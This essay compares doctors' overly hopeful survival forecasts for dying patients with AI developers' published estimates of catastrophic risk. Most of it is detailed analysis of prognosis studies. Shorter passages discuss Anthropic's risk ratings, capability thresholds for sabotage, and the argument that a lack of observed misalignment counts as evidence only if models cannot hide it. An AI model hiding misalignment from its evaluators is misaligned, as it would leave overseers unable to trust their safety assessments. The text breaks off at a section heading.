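# Doctors' overly hopeful prognoses as a precedent for AI developers' risk estimates, and how to elicit such estimates without inflation

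## Two kinds of expert estimate: a patient's survival and the risk from an AI system

A prognosis for a dying patient is mostly a forecast of how long the patient has left, usually made by a doctor who is also treating them. In most studies that compared these forecasts with when patients died, the doctors had been too hopeful. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now estimate how likely their own systems are to cause a catastrophe. They rely heavily on their staff's judgement, and some publish their estimates. Nobody yet has a set of outcomes to check these estimates against, so medicine is a useful precedent because its forecasts have been checked.

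*Complexities in Prognostication in Advanced Cancer* (Lamont and Christakis, 2003) describes Ms M, an 83-year-old woman who learned in late summer 1999 that she had cancer that had already spread. Her physician, Dr D, told her that she had months to live and would probably die by Christmas, and later recalled not having "a whole lot of doubt" about it. The pathologists thought the tumour had started in the stomach, where the outlook is especially poor. On a hunch, Dr D also had them test the cells for estrogen receptors. The test was positive, so Ms M began taking tamoxifen, a hormone drug for breast cancer, and the growths on her abdomen disappeared. She was still alive in June 2002, thirty-three months after the forecast, when an editor interviewed her.

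On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published an estimate of the risk that misalignment leads to catastrophe in settings where a lot depends on an AI system. Misalignment roughly means that the system acts on aims or reasoning its developers would reject. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change.

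Ms M outlived the date Dr D gave, which showed that the estimate was wrong. Anthropic described the risk as "low" without giving a date or a number, so the passing of a date can't show that its estimate was wrong.

### What a prognosis is for

Some medical decisions depend directly on expected survival. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* (1999), an earlier review article, describes two. To enter a hospice programme, which offers comfort and support instead of attempts at a cure, a patient must have an estimated six months or less to live. To enter a phase I trial, in which researchers look for the right dose of a new drug, a patient typically needs an estimated two to three months or more. A patient between those limits could qualify for either, so whether the doctor estimates two months or five can decide which kind of care the patient gets.

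Patients use the forecast too. Ms M immediately thought about putting her affairs in order, and about the friend who shared her home and could not easily live alone. The same review describes a study of 917 people with advanced lung or colon cancer. Among those whose doctors gave them less than a 10% chance of living six months, 43% believed their chance was at least 90%. These patients were 8.5 times as likely to favour aggressive treatment as patients with a more accurate view, and the patients who chose the most aggressive care did not live longer as a result. An overly pessimistic forecast can also do harm. Ms M was leaning towards comfort care alone, which would have meant missing the drug that probably gave her the extra years.

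Doctors' forecasts seem to be too hopeful because the doctor making the forecast is also looking after the patient. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (Alexander and Christakis, 2008) draws on economic models in which the doctor's own welfare includes the patient's feelings. In these models, a grim forecast hurts the doctor too. It hurts more if the doctor has to say it aloud, and more still if the doctor and patient are close. A hopeful forecast can also help doctors justify a treatment they have already chosen. And many doctors believe that bad news is itself harmful because it takes away hope. Lamont and Christakis suggest asking a colleague who has no prior relationship with the patient for the forecast.

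### The terms

A doctor may privately expect a patient to live for one length of time and tell the patient another. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) telephoned doctors who had just referred cancer patients to hospices in Chicago. They first asked for "your best estimate of how long you think this patient has to live". The answer is the *formulated estimate*. Twenty questions later, they asked what the doctor would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on a figure. That answer is the *communicated estimate*, though the study did not observe what doctors actually told patients. The median formulated estimate was 75 days, the median communicated estimate was 90 days, and the patients' median survival was 26 days. At an AI company, the formulated estimate is what an employee privately thinks the risk is, and the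 communicated estimate is what the employee or the company tells everyone else.

Both of those are single numbers, but a person usually considers a range of outcomes possible. A *belief distribution* spreads probability over that range. Alexander and Christakis, who used the same Chicago research, had asked doctors for the percentage chance that each patient would survive 7, 30, 90, 180 and 360 days. Ms M's case shows what a single number leaves out. In American registry data, cancer that had spread from the stomach had a median survival of 4.1 months, and the middle half of patients lived between 1.5 and 8.5 months. For breast cancer, the median was 18.5 months, and the middle half lived between 5.5 and 43.5 months. "By Christmas" was a reasonable guess for stomach cancer. If Dr D's beliefs had been spread over both diagnoses, they would have had a long tail extending past 2002.

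*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to estimate, for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. If the doctors were well calibrated, about one patient in ten should have died before the time that 90% were expected to outlive, and one in ten did. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because one patient's unlikely survival doesn't show that the stated odds were wrong.

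*Asymmetric loss* means that erring in one direction is worse for the forecaster than erring in the other. The standard example, which Alexander and Christakis retell, comes from a 1974 study of how houses were valued for tax in a Californian town. An assessor who valued a house too low lost the difference, while one who valued it too high by the same amount risked a long and expensive appeal. An assessor who knows this has good reason to set the value a little low.

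Unequal penalties for guessing too short and too long can change a doctor's forecast a lot, even when the doctor's beliefs stay the same. In an invented example, a doctor believes that a patient has a 50% chance of dying within 30 days and a 75% chance of dying within 90. If the penalty per day of error is the same in both directions, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the median, 30 days. Now suppose that each day of underestimate is penalized three times as heavily as each day of overestimate, because families resent a forecast that was too short. Adding a day to the forecast then lowers the expected penalty as long as the patient has more than a one-in-four chance of outliving it, so the best forecast becomes 90 days. In general, if *u* is the penalty per day of guessing too short and *o* the penalty per day of guessing too long, the best forecast is the point by which the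 patient has a *u*/(*u* + *o*) chance of having died. Somebody who hears only "90 days" cannot tell whether the doctor expects 90 or expects 30 and dislikes saying so, which is why it helps to ask about the distribution.

A *bias* is an error that leans one way on average, towards hope if it is optimistic and towards alarm if it is pessimistic, while *random error* is scatter around the truth. Doctors' forecasts have shown random error with hardly any bias. In a study of cancer patients who were still having treatment, the oncologists got survival roughly right for only a third of the incurable ones, and their misses split almost evenly between too long and too short. Doctors referring patients to hospice, however, mostly overestimate survival. Lamont and Christakis cite evidence that the average of several doctors' forecasts is more accurate than one doctor's, as one would expect if averaging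 cancels random error. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the doctors share: if ten doctors each overestimate survival by a month, their average is also a month too long.

### What AI companies' staff estimate

Staff at AI companies face three questions about risk that public discussion tends to conflate: whether a model has reached a capability threshold, how likely the company's current systems are to cause a particular harm, and how likely AI is to end in disaster.

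A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or reassess risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets out four. The first concerns AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second concerns help with new kinds. The third covers AI with enough access inside an important organisation to sabotage it. The fourth, automated research and development, is the most exactly defined. Anthropic will count it as reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. Judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold are used mostly by people inside the company, who decide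 what protections the model needs.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview had not reached the research threshold. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with it, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model. The model had topped out many of the tests with objective scores. The remaining evidence was noisy trend lines and staff impressions from using the model, including a survey, which Anthropic called "inherently subjective".

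Judgements of this kind can be partly checked. They concern an existing model, so outside testers can try it on the same work, and a doubling in the pace of progress should show up in later data, though whether automation caused it would remain a matter of opinion. The definitions also change. Anthropic's log of policy changes records a May 2026 revision to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects developers to reword a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless.

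Reaching a threshold does not by itself make the risk high. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold for known weapons. It applied its filters and access controls anyway, and put the remaining risk at "very low but not negligible".

That phrase is a risk rating. Such ratings usually appear in a *risk report*, in which an AI developer states how likely it thinks its systems are to cause catastrophic harm, and why. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Outside reviewers, employees and the public read it afterwards. In the first *Risk Report* under the policy (February 2026), Anthropic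 rated the risk "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by AI and known weapons, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons. It used these ratings to argue that its continued development of AI was worth the risk to society.

A rating of catastrophic risk means little until "catastrophic" is defined. The risk report uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic uses a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. An honest rater could therefore give the same system different ratings under the two definitions.

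A rating can hardly be checked against what happens. Suppose "very low" meant a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe each year and "low" meant one in a hundred (Anthropic has published no such figures). A year without catastrophe would then have a 99.9% chance under the first reading and 99% under the second, so it would take about 77 such years to make "very low" twice as well supported as "low". A lack of observed problems may also be misleading. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the August report and finds that much of the case rests on Anthropic not having observed serious misalignment. That counts as evidence only if the models can't hide it, and Anthropic argues that they probably can't.

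Outsiders can check the facts and the reasoning behind the rating, and may find it badly founded even if no harm follows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the reasoning in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the company had run contractors' chats without these filters for eleven months, and that in August it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

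*p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. As Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The estimates in the article include 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". No company procedure depends on these estimates, but journalists and campaigners use them, as do people trying to work out how worried insiders are.

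Nobody will ever directly check p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, no one will be scoring forecasts. If it never happens, that won't show that an estimate of 20% was wrong, since 20% implied that no catastrophe was the more likely outcome. The best available test is how accurate the same person's forecasts were on nearer questions with set dates.

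Confusing p(doom) with a risk rating can make compatible estimates seem contradictory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, while Anthropic rates the risks from its models as low. Both estimates can be sincere and correct, because the rating covers the company's present models and Amodei's figure covers whatever the whole industry goes on to build.

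### Which way hope pushes the number

Overly hopeful doctors overestimate how long a patient will live, while overly hopeful AI developers underestimate the risk from their systems. Both estimates are inflated in the sense that they are too hopeful. When the question is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the hopeful answer is "not yet". But an employee who is proud of the model may overrate what it can do, and enthusiasm for the product then makes the estimate more alarming.

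Estimates in both fields can also be too pessimistic, as Ms M's doctor's was. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* includes a set of 739 forecasts with a median of 25 days for patients who lived a median of 111 days, although overestimates outnumber underestimates in the review's table by thirteen to five. An AI developer that overstates its risks may hold back a useful system or spend effort on the wrong safeguards. Anthropic also argues in its policy that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

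According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument for its August rating led to "very low", but the company published the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. That is defensible, since an estimate close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. The argument may still be too hopeful, and Mowshowitz thinks parts of it are. But a reader who assumes that companies always soften their ratings, as a patient might assume of a doctor's forecast, would be wrong about the direction of this last adjustment.

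## How far doctors' estimates err, and what they tell patients

A single study supplies the claim that doctors overestimate dying patients' survival about fivefold. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, followed the patients whom five Chicago hospice programmes admitted over 130 days in 1996. When a hospice reported an admission, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had to live. They ended up with estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients, and with each patient's date of death. (The 2001 paper on disclosure by Lamont and Christakis, the same two people, covers the cancer patients in this survey.)

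Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived between 67% and 133% of the predicted time. By that test, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too hopeful and 17% were too gloomy. By a looser test, which allowed anything from half to double the predicted time, 34% were accurate, 55% too hopeful and 11% too gloomy. Of the patients, 42% died within a month of the predicted date, 46% at least a month before it and 13% at least a month after it.

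The doctors' estimates would probably have looked worse if the study had included every patient. The researchers left out 51 patients who died before the hospice could report them, and 66 more whose doctors they reached only after the patient had died. These patients lived for a very short time, and forecasts for such patients are the most likely to be too long.

Survival near death varies so much that even an ideal forecaster would do badly on this test. Suppose that all the patients in a group have the same constant chance of dying on any given day, and that a doctor who knows this chance exactly forecasts the median survival time. That doctor would be accurate 23% of the time, too hopeful 37% and too gloomy 40%. The real doctors' accuracy, 20%, was hardly lower. The evidence of bias is that they were too hopeful far more often than too gloomy. Even an ideal doctor who forecast the mean,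 which exceeds the median because a few patients live for a long time, would be too hopeful only 49% of the time and too gloomy 26%.

### Where the factor of 5.3 comes from

Christakis and Lamont divided each patient's predicted survival by the actual survival and averaged the 468 ratios, which gave 5.3. Using the same survey, Alexander and Christakis report a mean estimate of 106.6 days and a mean survival of 62.2 days. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.7. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because averaging the ratios gives enormous weight to patients who die almost at once.

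Two invented patients show how much the measures can differ. A doctor gives one patient 30 days and the other 150, but the first dies on day 2 and the second lives for 300 days. The ratios of estimated to actual survival are 15 and 0.5, so the average ratio is 7.75 and the doctor looks almost eight times too hopeful. But the mean estimate is 90 days and the mean survival is 151, so by that measure the doctor was far too pessimistic. The ratio can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit and can become very large when a patient dies within days.

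The Chicago results were similar. The 251 patients who died within 30 days had an average ratio of about 8 and account for 81% of the sum of ratios behind the 5.3 average. The other 217 patients averaged 2.2. The 55 patients whose doctors gave them more than 180 days also had a large effect, making up 12% of the sample but 42% of the sum.

The ratio of the medians falls between 1.7 and 5.3. For the cancer patients, the median forecast was 75 days and the median survival 26, a ratio of about 2.9. None of the three is the true factor, because long survivors dominate the 1.7 and rapid deaths dominate the 5.3. Dividing every Chicago estimate by 5.3 would overcorrect badly, bringing the mean forecast down to 20 days for patients who lived a mean of 62. Colin Murray Parkes, who had published a study of such forecasts in 1972, wrote in a commentary printed with Christakis and Lamont's paper that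 halving all the predictions would have made them only marginally more accurate.

The paper also has a table of error by length of survival, but its column heading, "% overestimate", is misleading. The figures are predicted survival as a percentage of actual survival. The entry of 71 for patients who lived more than 180 days therefore means that their doctors' estimates were on average 29% too short, not 71% too long.

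The other problem is that the study grouped patients by how long they lived. The average ratio of predicted to actual survival was 8 for patients who died within 30 days, 2.9 for those who lived 31 to 90 days, 1.4 for those who lived 91 to 180 days, and 0.7 for the longest survivors. Christakis and Lamont concluded that error shrinks as patients are less ill. But grouping patients by survival would produce this pattern even if the doctors had no bias. Suppose a hundred patients look identical to their doctor, and half will die on day 10 and half on day 110. A doctor who forecasts 60 days for everyone is exactly right on average, but the forecast is six times too long for the first half and 45% too short for the second.

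A fair test groups patients by the forecast they received and then looks at how long each group lived. Christakis and Lamont grouped patients by forecast, but they averaged the individual ratios of predicted to actual survival within each group. These averages rose from 1.9 for forecasts of up to 30 days to 18.7 for forecasts beyond 180 days. The unbiased doctor with the hundred patients would score 3.3 on that measure. The mean or median survival in each group would have shown whether the forecasts were too hopeful.

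### Acquaintance, optimism and experience

Christakis and Lamont wrote that the better a doctor knew the patient, the more likely the doctor was to err. A natural interpretation is that doctors grow attached to their patients and so become too hopeful about them. Julia Smith took roughly this view in another commentary printed with the paper. She described a woman in her sixties with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with bleeding. Smith was optimistic and did not want to frighten her, so she did not bring up resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a ventilator in intensive care, which angered her husband.

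Christakis and Lamont's regression, however, links longer acquaintance to excessive pessimism. It compared the odds of an overly optimistic or overly pessimistic estimate with the odds of an accurate one, holding other features of the doctor and patient constant. Each extra year that a doctor had known the patient raised the odds of an overly pessimistic estimate by 12% (confidence interval 2% to 22%), the only effect of acquaintance for which they give a figure. Overly pessimistic estimates were also more likely after a recent examination, with the odds falling by 3% for each further day since the doctor had last examined the patient.

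About three-quarters of the doctors rated themselves as optimists, but these self-ratings did not predict their errors. Alexander and Christakis later ran their own regressions on the survey, expecting doctors with closer relationships to their patients to make more hopeful forecasts. They found no detectable effect of the length of the relationship, the number of recent contacts or the doctor's self-described optimism.

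Doctors in the top quarter for years of practice had 63% lower odds of an over-hopeful estimate than the others, and 78% lower odds of an over-gloomy one. Since both kinds of error fell, experience seems to have reduced the scatter at least as much as the lean towards hope. This result needs some caution, because the comparison without statistical adjustments showed no important difference by years in practice. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* covers 17 studies that compared kinds of clinician. A 1994 study of oncologists also found that the more experienced ones were more accurate, but several others found no difference, and no profession or specialty was consistently more accurate.

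The two analyses of the Chicago survey disagree on which patients get the most hopeful forecasts. Christakis and Lamont found that cancer patients were the most likely to get an over-hopeful forecast (67%, against 51% of patients with neither cancer nor AIDS), while Alexander and Christakis found less bias for cancer patients. Christakis and Lamont also found that women were more likely than men to get an over-gloomy forecast, while Alexander and Christakis found that women got more over-hopeful ones. The methods differ, but findings that reverse between two analyses of the same patients are not safe to rely on.

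### From private belief to spoken estimate

Alexander and Christakis argue that doctors' forecasts become more hopeful in stages. The doctor's belief distribution is already too hopeful, the single best guess is more hopeful than the distribution, and the figure the doctor would tell the patient is more hopeful still. They could test this because the survey had asked each doctor for all three.

Patients lived a mean of 62.2 days. Doctors' best guesses averaged 106.6 days, and the figures they would have given patients averaged 116.1 days. The best guesses were therefore about 44 days too long on average, and the figures for patients would have added about ten more. If every doctor had told patients exactly what they told the researchers, more than four-fifths of the excess would have remained.

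Alexander and Christakis also estimate how unequal the penalties for erring in each direction must be to produce forecasts like these. Their loss function, as printed, is

L = [α + (1 − 2α) · 1(y < ŷ)] · |y − ŷ|^p

where *y* is actual survival, *ŷ* is the forecast, and the term 1(y < ŷ) equals one if the patient died sooner than forecast and zero otherwise. A day of guessing too short therefore carries a weight of α, and a day of guessing too long carries 1 − α. If α is 0.5, the penalties are equal. If it is above 0.5, guessing too short costs more, so a forecaster leans towards long estimates. When *p* is 1, the formula for estimating α reduces to the share of forecasts that turned out too long.

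Since the doctors were mostly too hopeful, α ought to be well above 0.5. The published values are 0.20 for the belief distribution, 0.22 for the best guess and 0.35 for the figure the doctor would tell the patient. Taken literally, these would mean that doctors prefer to underestimate survival. They are probably the shares of forecasts that turned out too short, which would fit Christakis and Lamont's counts. On either reading, the values move closer to 0.5 at each stage, which means towards equal penalties, but Alexander and Christakis describe the rise as growing bias. Their asymmetry figures therefore cannot show that bias grows at each stage.

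So the evidence for a step from belief distribution to best guess is weak. The paper gives no figure in days for the belief distribution. It only shows graphs, in which the best guess tends to be longer. The authors also summarised each distribution by the day on which the doctor gave the patient a 50% chance of still being alive, which they call the mean but is actually the median. A few long survivors pull a mean above the median, so a doctor who understood "how long" as a request for the average would give a longer answer than the median without being any more hopeful.

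There is better evidence that doctors' spoken estimates differ from their best guesses. The survey's averages are weak evidence of this because they describe different groups, with spoken estimates for only about 260 patients and best guesses for about 470. Lamont and Christakis provide firmer evidence for the patients with cancer by comparing the two estimates for the same patient.

### What doctors would tell a patient who insisted

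Lamont and Christakis could compare doctors' own survival estimates with what they would tell an insistent patient for 300 cancer patients. The doctor would give the same figure in 37% of cases, a different one in 40.3%, and none in 22.7%. Of the 121 patients who would have heard a different figure, 85 would have heard a longer one and 36 a shorter one. The longer figures exceeded the doctor's own estimate by a median of 31 days, and by at least 60 days in 21 cases. The shorter ones fell below it by a median of 19 days.

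The median communicated estimate was 90 days, about 3.5 times the median survival of 26 days. That estimate covers only the 232 patients whose doctors would have given them a figure.

Doctors who would tell the patient nothing had just given the researchers an estimate. Those who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of telling the patient nothing rather than their actual estimate. Low confidence would be a good reason to stay silent if it meant the estimate was less accurate, but Lamont and Christakis cite earlier research that found no link. In a later study, *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists rated their confidence in 200 forecasts, and the ratings did not predict which forecasts were right either.

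The most experienced quarter of doctors had nearly three times the odds of preferring to give patients no estimate. In the wider survey, these doctors made the fewest errors, so those with the best estimates were the most likely to withhold them. Lamont and Christakis suggest that long practice may teach doctors that their forecasts are unreliable, or that the difference may be generational, since the older doctors trained in the 1950s and 1960s, when the profession commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients.

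Some doctors seem to have corrected for optimism, or tried to. Those who had referred at least two patients to hospice in the previous quarter had eleven times the odds of giving a figure shorter than their own estimate. There were only 36 such cases, and the confidence interval runs from 3 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The direction is plausible, though, because a doctor who has often seen patients die sooner than expected might well give a shorter figure.

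Doctors also seemed to soften the worst forecasts most. On average, they expected 81 days of survival for patients they would give a longer figure, 92 for those they would tell nothing, 117 for those they would tell frankly and 128 for those they would give a shorter figure. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because if a doctor forgot the first answer and made a new estimate, a low first answer would tend to be followed by a higher second one by chance alone. Lamont and Christakis acknowledge that some doctors may have forgotten, but think this is unlikely to explain much because the two questions came only about two minutes apart and most of the changes were optimistic.

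These answers were about a hypothetical patient who insisted on being told. Doctors may well volunteer less to a patient who doesn't ask. Evidence from actual practice is patchier, but it suggests that doctors often say nothing about prognosis or are vague about it.

Shiraishi, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, reviewed the records of 620 patients at a Japanese university hospital who had stopped cancer treatment. They found no forecast for 36 patients, and for another 119 they found only wording too vague to convert into a number, such as "short prognosis" or a remark that the patient could deteriorate at any time. The study covered written notes rather than conversations with patients, but a doctor who writes nothing definite for colleagues is unlikely to be more definite with the patient.

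Patients' own accounts are similar. *Breaking the Conspiracy of Silence*, in The ASCO Post, describes a study of people with advanced cancer in which 38% said they had never discussed life expectancy with their oncologist. Some may have had the conversation but forgotten it or not taken it in. Where custom puts the family first, patients may learn their prognosis after their relatives do. In *Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China*, 44% of 373 nurses reported giving families the full prognosis, and 20% reported giving it to patients.

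Patients can be too hopeful even when their doctors are not, so a patient's mistaken belief is poor evidence of what the doctor said. In SUPPORT, a large American hospital study, cancer patients generally overestimated their survival, although their doctors' estimates were accurate on average. Zhong and Lynn, in *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, allow that poor communication may be to blame, but point out that these patients had known for more than a month that their cancer had spread and could have found survival figures in many places.

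### How general the optimism is

The Chicago results were extreme. *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) pooled 1,563 forecasts from eight studies in Britain, Italy and the United States. The median forecast was 42 days and the median survival was 29. A quarter of the forecasts were right to within a week, 27% were at least four weeks too long, and 12% were at least four weeks too short.

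In seven of the eight studies, the median forecast was longer than the median survival. In five of those seven it was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, but it was about three times as long in the Chicago survey and four times as long in a 1987 British study of 50 patients. In both of these, doctors were referring patients to a hospice. The pooled figures are not fully independent of Christakis's earlier work, since he co-wrote the review and 326 of the patients came from the Chicago survey. Glare and colleagues judged that all eight studies had some risk of bias in their methods, and that half had a high risk.

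The forecasts still carried a lot of information. When doctors predicted that one patient would outlive another, they were usually right. The rank correlation between forecast and survival was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. This correlation held for forecasts of up to six months but not for longer ones. In two Italian studies with fuller data, forecasts explained 46% of the variation in survival among the sickest patients and 24% among the fittest. The Chicago table gives the opposite impression because it sorts patients by how long they lived.

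*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* is broader, with 42 studies and over 12,000 forecasts for patients with any diagnosis. It did not pool the results because the studies were so different, but noted that pooling would have made the forecasts a little under twice as long as survival, 44 days against 25. Two entries in its table of median forecasts appear to be wrong. One of them, a set of 739 forecasts with a median of 25 days, is the table's largest underestimate and would support the case that doctors are sometimes too gloomy. But the review elsewhere calls those forecasts overly optimistic, as does *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, so they should not count as an example of pessimism. The 25 may be a number of weeks.

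The other entry errs in the opposite direction. It gives a median survival of 21 days for a 1985 British study, which is impossible because the middle half of the patients lived between 43 and 180 days. Glare and colleagues, who had the individual patients' figures, give 120 days, so the doctors in that study underestimated survival by more than a month. Correcting both entries leaves the review's tally at thirteen overestimates and five underestimates. Three of the five underestimates were within a week of actual survival.

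Nothing suggests that doctors have improved. The 739 forecasts came from radiation oncologists at a Toronto clinic. When Razvi, Chan and colleagues repeated the exercise there with patients referred between 2014 and 2017, in *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction*, accuracy was significantly lower. In the Japanese hospital that Shiraishi and colleagues studied, the median forecast was 45 days and the median survival was 26 days.

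Larger studies show a weaker tendency to overestimate survival. A 2016 Japanese study, included in the review *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, used much the same test of accuracy as Christakis and Lamont on forecasts for 2,036 palliative care patients. It found 35% of forecasts accurate and 45% too long, leaving about 20% too short.

The largest dataset comes from London, where clinicians creating an urgent care record had to choose a prognosis of days, weeks, months, a year or years. Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, compared 98,187 of these choices with how long the patients lived. They took "days" to mean under 14 days, "weeks" to mean under 60, and "months" to mean under a year. Clinicians chose the right category for 62% of patients, overestimated survival for 23% and underestimated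 it for 15%.

Orlovic and colleagues grouped patients by forecast, so their figures allow a fair test of the forecasts, which the Chicago table does not. Patients with a forecast of "days" lived a median of 4 days, those with "weeks" 24 days, those with "months" 146 days and those with "years" 639 days. Each median falls inside its category. Among patients with a forecast of "months", 30% died sooner and 37% lived more than a year, so if anything those forecasts tended to be too pessimistic.

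But the categories are wide, so a doctor who expects eleven months for a patient who dies after two and a half counts as right. Nearly half of the patients were still alive when the researchers extracted the data, which makes the figures for long survivors less certain. Among the cancer patients, most of whom had died, forecasts were too long twice as often as they were too short. Among patients with dementia or frailty, the two errors were almost equally common.

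| Patients | Number | Forecast too long | About right | Forecast too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hospices (Christakis and Lamont) | 468 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| Japanese palliative care, 2016 | 2,036 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| London, cancer (Orlovic and colleagues) | 27,635 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| London, dementia or frailty (Orlovic and colleagues) | 20,475 | 22% | 58% | 20% |
| Cancer outpatients, eight oncologists | 200 | 23% | 33.5% | 43.5% |

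The London rows count a forecast as right if it named the right category, so their middle column is not comparable with the others. The ratio of too-long to too-short forecasts is more informative. It ranges from nearly four to one in Chicago to almost one to two among the cancer outpatients, who lived a median of 7.6 months and whose oncologists were more often too pessimistic than too optimistic.

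The strongest evidence of doctors with no overall bias comes from SUPPORT, which Zhong and Lynn analysed in reply to the 1999 review article that had called doctors' errors systematically optimistic. In SUPPORT, 484 doctors estimated the chances that 1,757 hospital patients with advanced cancer would survive two months and six months. On average, their estimates were almost identical to the proportions who survived. When Zhong and Lynn split the patients by diagnosis, the average estimates were off by up to 9%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Doctors whose estimates differed from a statistical model's were as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful.

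SUPPORT differed from the Chicago survey in both its patients and its question. Its patients were in hospital and not all of them were within weeks of death, and the researchers asked for probabilities instead of a length of time. Zhong and Lynn mention all of these as possible reasons for the better result, but their data cannot separate them. The oncologists in Stockler and colleagues' study were also well calibrated, but that study too differed in both respects. Its patients were newly referred, with a median survival of 12 months, and the doctors gave a range.

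When doctors are too hopeful, much of their error comes from missing deaths that are very close. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients newly referred to palliative care, doctors predicted only 37% of the deaths that came within a week. When they did predict a death within the week, they were right 77% of the time. In the Japanese hospital, doctors identified 37% of the patients who died within three weeks and rarely raised a false alarm. Doctors in these studies were reluctant to forecast an imminent death, or unable to see it coming.

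### Why doctors err towards hope

The Chicago regressions offer little support for the most intuitive explanation of doctors' optimism, which is attachment to the patient. Doctors may also want to justify a treatment already under way. The Chicago study didn't test this motive directly, but it can't account for much of the result, because patients entering hospice have mostly given up treatment aimed at a cure.

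Alexander and Christakis put more weight on the burden that bad news places on the doctor. But their method infers this burden from the errors. It assumes that doctors know the true odds and shade their forecasts, so it treats any overestimate as a preference for overestimating. The doctors' stated probabilities were also too hopeful, which suggests that many were mistaken about the odds. Alexander and Christakis themselves suggest that doctors learn reasonably from evidence but start with overly hopeful beliefs. Such doctors would overestimate survival even if bad news were no burden to them.

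Reluctance to give bad news better explains what doctors then tell patients. Doctors asked about the same patient two minutes later were more than twice as likely to lengthen the figure they would give the patient as to shorten it. Neither the patient's condition nor the doctor's information had changed. Forgetting the first figure may account for some of the changes, but it would not push so many of them in one direction.

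The timing of hospice referral may explain a good part of the remaining error. In her commentary, Smith notes that most patients reach hospice during a period of rapid physical change, often in crisis. A study that starts at admission therefore catches patients just as they begin to decline fast, when the doctor may still be thinking of how they were a month before. In the Netherlands, patients qualified for publicly funded end-of-life care once a doctor judged that they had less than 90 days to live. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* reports that 87.6% of them died within that limit. Median survival was only 15 days, however, so doctors recognised most of the deaths very late.

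This would also explain why the largest overestimates come from hospice referrals and the smallest from outpatients and newly referred patients. Alexander and Christakis thought the bias might instead be larger for patients with years to live. They reasoned that hospice should be among the easiest settings for an honest forecast, since doctor and patient had already accepted that death was near. Studies of patients with longer to live haven't found a larger bias, though they also differ from the Chicago study in their doctors and questions.

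Late referral only partly excuses the doctors, because it was a known pattern that a well-calibrated forecaster would have allowed for. Christakis and Lamont note that doctors thought patients should ideally receive three months of hospice care, while patients typically received about one. A Chicago doctor who had started from that typical stay and adjusted for the individual patient would have given a far shorter forecast than the doctors' average of 107 days.

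Learning from past cases seems to correct doctors' private estimates more than the ones they give patients. Alexander and Christakis found that doctors who had recently referred more patients to hospice had less biased probabilities and best guesses. The effect on what they would tell the patient was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that doctors overestimate survival in private partly because they have seen too few such patients die, and raise the figure further in conversation because of who is listening.

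## Whether the pattern carries over to AI developers' staff

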